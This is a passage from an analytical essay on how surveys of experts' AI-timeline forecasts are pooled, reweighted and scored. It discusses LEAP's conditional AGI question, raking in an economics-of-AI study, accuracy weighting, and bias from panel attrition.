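(For FAOL, Adamczewski's table gives 2110, while Grace and colleagues give 2116.) The move from 2047 to 2073 comes mostly from pooling two questions with very different answers, rather than from better statistics. Adamczewski pools them because he regards them as two wordings of the same question, and because readers otherwise pick the date they prefer. Pooling is reasonable, but it hides a disagreement that nobody has explained. He is much less sure about using the median, and says he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

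The averaging method also determines how much a strong sceptic counts. If one expert gives a 10 percent chance and another gives 1 percent, the mean is 5.5 percent. If the sceptic says 0.1 percent instead, the mean falls only to 5.05 percent, although her odds are about ten times lower. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which would fall from 3.2 to 1.0 percent. Adamczewski couldn't use it here because many respondents gave exactly 0 or 100 percent, and a single such answer can determine the result. With the ordinary mean, losing a few sceptics from a survey has a limited effect, almost regardless of how extreme they were.

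### LEAP's two-step question about AGI

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI in two steps. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then said when they expected this to happen, assuming that it would.

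The median expert gave a probability of 80 percent. The median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

These dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. To get an overall probability, we have to multiply the two answers. If p is the chance of AGI before 2100 and G(t) is the chance that it arrives by year t given that it arrives before 2100, then

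overall chance by year t = p × G(t)

For a single expert whose answers match the medians, this gives the following.

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

This expert's overall chance of AGI reaches 50 percent when G(t) reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. If G(t) rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057 or 2058, rather than in 2050. If she had given AGI less than a 50 percent chance before 2100, she would have no even-odds date this century, however early her conditional date was.

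The institute explains the condition in its announcement, but the heading above the result omits it and gives 2050 as the median forecast. A reader who repeats only the heading makes nearly the same mistake as an analyst who discards "never" answers. For the expert in the table, that mistake makes the date seven or eight years too early.

The two-step design is still a good way to question reluctant experts. Someone who doubts that AGI will ever arrive can give it a 5 percent chance, then say when it would most likely arrive if she is wrong, without seeming to predict that it will. But because the second step asks for a year, it may produce earlier dates than a question about probabilities would.

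The calculation works for one person but not necessarily for a panel, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year.

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year if it arrives | Chance by 2050 if it arrives | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2070 | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 2035 | 80% | 64% |
| C | 30% | 2050 | 50% | 15% |

The median probability is 80 percent and the median year is 2050, just as in LEAP, but the median overall chance by 2050 is 19 percent, not 40 percent. If A and C swapped their beliefs about timing, A would give an overall chance of 47.5 percent and C would give 6 percent. The median overall chance would then rise to 47.5 percent, although both published medians would stay the same.

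The institute has both answers from every expert, so it could multiply them for each person and publish the median of the results.

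## Tests of reweighting

When organisers know which experts are under-represented, they can reweight the answers and see how much the forecast changes. The LEAP organisers have done this, and so has a 2026 study of AI's effects on the economy. Most forecasts hardly changed, but one fall predicted in the economics study became about two thirds larger.

### Economists on the effects of AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI industry staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The outcomes included annual GDP growth and the labour-force participation rate (the share of people aged 16 or over who have a job or are looking for one). Participants gave an overall forecast for each outcome, then separate forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by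 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers paid experts $100 an hour, but only 147 of the 4,866 they contacted (3 percent) finished it. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, they had answers from 69 economists.

They reweighted these 69 to resemble all the economists they had invited: specialists in AI, specialists in growth and technology, and famous economists such as Nobel laureates. The participants had much less experience than the invited group as a whole, and a larger share of them were European.

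| Trait | Participants | Everyone invited |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years' experience | 31% | 15% |
| 11 to 20 years | 44% | 28% |
| More than 20 years | 26% | 57% |
| Based in North America | 35% | 55% |
| Based in Europe | 60% | 41% |

The researchers used raking, a method that adjusts the weights to match the target on one trait at a time, repeating until the sample matches on all of them. Because there were so few economists, the researchers matched them only on experience and continent. The economist with the largest weight counted 12.9 times as much as the one with the smallest.

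The weights did not account for fame or citations, although famous economists made up 11 percent of those invited and only two of the 69 participants (3 percent). Weighting by experience probably helps a little, since well-known economists tend to be older, but it can't show what the famous economists who declined would have said.

The table shows the median economist's forecasts with and without weights.

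| Forecast | Year | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, overall | 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth, overall | 2050 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth, rapid AI progress | 2030 | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth, rapid AI progress | 2050 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Participation, overall | 2030 | 61.4% | 61.0% |
| Participation, overall | 2050 | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Participation, rapid AI progress | 2030 | 60.0% | 59.1% |
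| Participation, rapid AI progress | 2050 | 58.0% | 55.0% |

(These figures come from the study's charts. Its text differs by up to 0.2 points for two of the participation forecasts.)

Karger and colleagues describe the effect of the weights as minimal in one place, but in another they call it moderate to large for participation. They argue that even the larger changes don't affect their conclusions, because these changes are well within the range between the 10th and 90th percentile forecasts. This test is lenient because the range shows how unsure economists are about the economy in 2050, whereas the weights are meant to correct an error in measuring what economists think. By the same test, researchers surveying experts on AI timelines could publish a median that is ten years too early and dismiss the error because every expert is unsure by decades.

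The labor force participation rate was 62.6 percent in 2025. If AI progress is rapid, economists forecast a fall of 4.6 points by 2050 without weights and 7.6 with them. The study's summary attributes roughly half of the weighted fall, or around ten million jobs, to AI. This seems to be the gap between the overall forecast and the rapid one, which is 3.3 points with weights and 2.0 without. Without weights, the headline figure would therefore have been about six million jobs. Economists expect rapid AI progress to reduce participation either way, but the number that people are likely to quote depends heavily on the weights.

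The same weights made the economists look more cautious about growth and more pessimistic about participation. The direction of nonresponse bias on one question is therefore a poor guide to its direction on another. Missing experts could make a survey's HLMI date too early and its FAOL date too late.

The study has no arrival dates. Its nearest equivalent is the probability of each AI scenario by 2030. After weighting, economists on average gave slow progress a 38.6 percent chance, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. Participants estimated how likely each scenario was to be an expert panel's most common choice, which avoids LEAP's confusion between vote shares and probabilities. But the questionnaire showed them LEAP's average forecasts of the vote, which may have influenced their answers.

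The published test of the weights covers growth and participation but not these probabilities. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they disagreed about the pace of AI. The changes in the table may therefore be little help in predicting how reweighting would change a milestone date.

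The researchers weighted only the economists' responses, because the other expert groups were too small. They sent about 2,200 invitations to AI industry staff (before removing duplicates), and 30 people completed the survey. The study therefore has no weighted forecast for industry staff, the group that the AI Impacts organisers worry about missing.

Excluding answers sometimes changed the results as much as weighting did. The researchers flagged contradictory forecasts, such as an overall forecast outside the range of the same person's three scenario forecasts. They let people revise these, then dropped any that still had this contradiction. This reduced the public sample for GDP growth from 401 people to 261. Together, the revisions and exclusions lowered the public's median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress from 5.0 to 4.5 percent.

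### Weights in LEAP and the AI Impacts surveys

Murphy and colleagues also used raking for LEAP's experts but included more traits: experience, age, gender, continent, education, ties to effective altruism and employment at a leading AI lab. They took their targets from the first list of 1,773 people, so experts added in the later expansion count in the results but do not affect the targets.

| | First list | Wave 1, unweighted | Wave 1, weighted |
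|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Staff at leading AI labs | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Average experience | 14 years | 12 years | 13 years |

They also gave computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers equal weight as groups. Industry staff made up about 32 percent of the first list but count for 25 percent of the weighted result. Equal weighting is a decision about what "the average expert" should mean and does not correct for nonresponse. Another organiser could reasonably choose different shares.

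To measure the effect of the weights, Murphy and colleagues subtracted the unweighted median from the weighted one for each forecast. They divided this difference by the standard deviation of the answers so they could compare questions with different units.

| Wave | Largest decrease | Middle half of the effects | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.24 | −0.07 to 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.38 | 0 to 0 | 0.19 |
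| 3 | −0.23 | −0.09 to 0 | 0.28 |

The median effect was zero in all three waves. If experts' dates for a milestone had a standard deviation of 20 years, the middle half of the effects would each move the median date by less than two years, but the largest effect in the table would move it by almost eight.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, partly because experts tend to give round numbers. If many experts answer 20 percent, the median can stay at 20 percent even when the weights on answers above and below it change considerably.

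Two imbalances could also have cancelled each other out. Suppose people with ties to effective altruism and staff at leading labs expect a milestone in 2035, everyone else expects it in 2050, and nobody belongs to both groups. With LEAP's unweighted shares, the mean is 2044.6. Correcting only the share of people with these ties moves the mean 2.1 years later, and correcting only the share of lab staff moves it 1.5 years earlier. Correcting both moves it 0.6 years later. Murphy and colleagues could rule this out by publishing the effect of each trait separately.

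LEAP weights experts' answers when calculating their medians, but uses unweighted answers in the statistical tests that compare experts with other groups. LEAP also doesn't use members' wave 1 forecasts to set the weights, though these could help correct for later attrition.

The AI Impacts headline dates count every respondent equally, so industry researchers get no extra weight even though few of them replied. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with nonrespondents on several traits, which provides some of the information needed to construct weights. The earlier calculation for researchers who studied in Asia suggested a shift of less than a year. Weighting on all the traits together could produce a larger shift or, as in the LEAP example, a smaller one.

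### Weights that reward accuracy

The weights described so far are meant to estimate what the invited experts think. Accuracy weights instead give more influence to people with good forecasting records, in order to improve the combined forecast. The forecast may then be more accurate, but it no longer describes expert opinion. For example, if Ines has the best record in her survey, accuracy weighting increases her influence even if company researchers like her are already over-represented.

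The best-known version is Cooke's method, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed to combine expert judgments. The organiser adds test questions whose answers she knows or will soon learn, but the experts do not know. For each question, experts give a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of falling below. Over 20 test questions, the true answer should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low value and above the high value about once each. If it exceeds an expert's high value eight times, that expert's calibration score is close to zero.

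Experts could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so a separate score rewards narrow ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the organiser can give no weight to anyone below a minimum calibration score. Like nonresponse, this cutoff removes some experts' views from the result, but it does so deliberately.

For AI timelines, it is hard to find test questions that measure the right skill. Nobody has a track record of predicting when HLMI will arrive, so organisers would have to test experts on nearer events, such as next year's benchmark scores. Experts who predict these well may be no better than their colleagues at predicting what AI can do in 2045. Organisers could instead give more weight to experts who respond well to new evidence, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that repeated surveys such as LEAP may help to identify them.

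### Accurate forecasters and their long-run views

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers one test, because its participants answered both short-term and long-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) scores participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These covered subjects including bioweapons, carbon capture and AI benchmarks. The tournament had 172 questions, according to the institute's shorter account, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

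Overall, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress on the benchmarks MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

Murphy and colleagues report that the study found no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs. This matters for accuracy weights because their effect on an average follows the same formula as nonresponse bias, with each person's weight w in place of the response probability:

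weighted mean − unweighted mean = Cov(w, Y) / w̄

If people with good short-term records have, on average, the same long-term views as everyone else, the covariance is zero and weighting does not change the average forecast. So giving accurate forecasters more influence in the tournament would probably have barely changed the average long-run forecasts.

The finding may not hold for AI timelines, however. A score based on a few dozen questions depends partly on luck, which weakens its correlation with people's beliefs. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and a long-run belief is 0.4, but skill accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores. The correlation between the scores and the belief would then be about 0.2. That is roughly the smallest correlation that reaches statistical significance in a sample of 100 people, so a study of that size would miss the relationship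 about half the time. Skill at forecasting carbon capture may also have little to do with skill at judging AI.

People with very different timelines may also have given similar forecasts for the next two or three years. If a researcher who expects HLMI in 2035 and one who expects it in 2100 both predicted the same benchmark score for 2024, the actual score can't show which is right about HLMI. The LEAP organisers therefore plan to look for near-term questions on which groups with different long-run views disagree.

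Murphy and colleagues worried that some members of LEAP's public sample might have misunderstood the questions or made little effort. They found 832 members who had answered 24 short-term questions in an earlier project, on subjects such as the temperature in May 2025 and Meta's share price at the end of that month. They compared the AI forecasts of the more accurate half of this group with those of the less accurate half.

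The more accurate and less accurate halves did not differ significantly on 34 of the 68 forecasts where one direction clearly meant faster AI progress. On the others, the more accurate half expected less progress on about 19 and more on about 15. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce only three or four significant differences in 68 independent comparisons. So accuracy was probably associated with different answers to particular questions, but the more accurate half did not generally expect faster or slower progress. The same might not be true of experts, and predicting a share price a month ahead is a poor test of whether someone understands AI.

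### What a wrong forecast reveals about missing experts

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members to predict the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. A reader commented under the institute's post that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, and that the best earlier models had solved one each. Each problem therefore counted for almost seven points, so the size of the forecasting error depends on very few problems.

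The panel's forecast may have been too low because the experts who expected faster progress had left, or because the experts were wrong. By wave 3, about three quarters of the original experts were still answering. If the proportion was similar in this wave, and all the missing experts would have forecast at least 33 percent for 2026, at least a third of the remaining experts must also have forecast that much for the full panel's median to reach 33 percent. Anyone with the individual answers can check this. If fewer than a third did, attrition can't account for the whole error.

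The tournament results suggest that the experts underestimated AI progress mainly because they misjudged it, not because of who dropped out. About half of the experts dropped out, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did, and both groups underestimated progress. If dropout had been the main cause, the superforecasters should have done noticeably better. This evidence is indirect, because the two groups differed in many other ways.

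Reweighting does little to correct an error that all the experts share. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so if every forecast is too low, the average will be too low whatever the weights.

Comparing the accuracy of leavers and stayers would be more direct. This requires a question that everyone answered before anyone left, such as the wave 1 question about the best AI score on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark by the start of 2026. If both groups' forecasts were equally far from the actual score, the departures did not make the panel less accurate. If the leavers' forecasts were much closer, the panel lost some of its better forecasters, and its later forecasts deserve less trust.

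The comparison would need many questions, because a poor forecaster can score well on a single question by luck. Suppose Ines gives an event a 20 percent chance, a colleague gives it 60 percent, and it happens. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Ines gets 0.64 and her colleague gets 0.16, but if 20 percent was a sensible estimate, Ines was unlucky. A member who left after one wave has answered only five or six questions, so the organisers would have to compare average scores for whole groups.

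Murphy and colleagues say that they will monitor attrition to see whether it biases their results. They also plan to score individuals and groups of experts as questions resolve, but the analyses they list do not compare experts who leave the panel with those who stay. Such a comparison would need a careful count of leavers, because the published total may leave out some people who answered only the first survey. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts across three waves, but the questionnaire for the economics study quotes preliminary LEAP results from 361 experts in June 2025. The larger number would explain the 23 percent fall in completions after wave 1, while the smaller number can't.

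The organisers also intend to show members their own scores. This could improve later forecasts, but members who see low scores might be more likely to leave. The remaining panel would then have a better average record even if nobody's forecasting had improved. Scoring everyone who answered wave 1, including those who have left, would avoid this problem.

The roughly 93 percent of experts on LEAP's extended list who never took part can't be scored, because they submitted no forecasts. The organisers could ask a random sample of them for a single near-term forecast, which would take a few minutes, and compare their accuracy with the panel's once the result is known.
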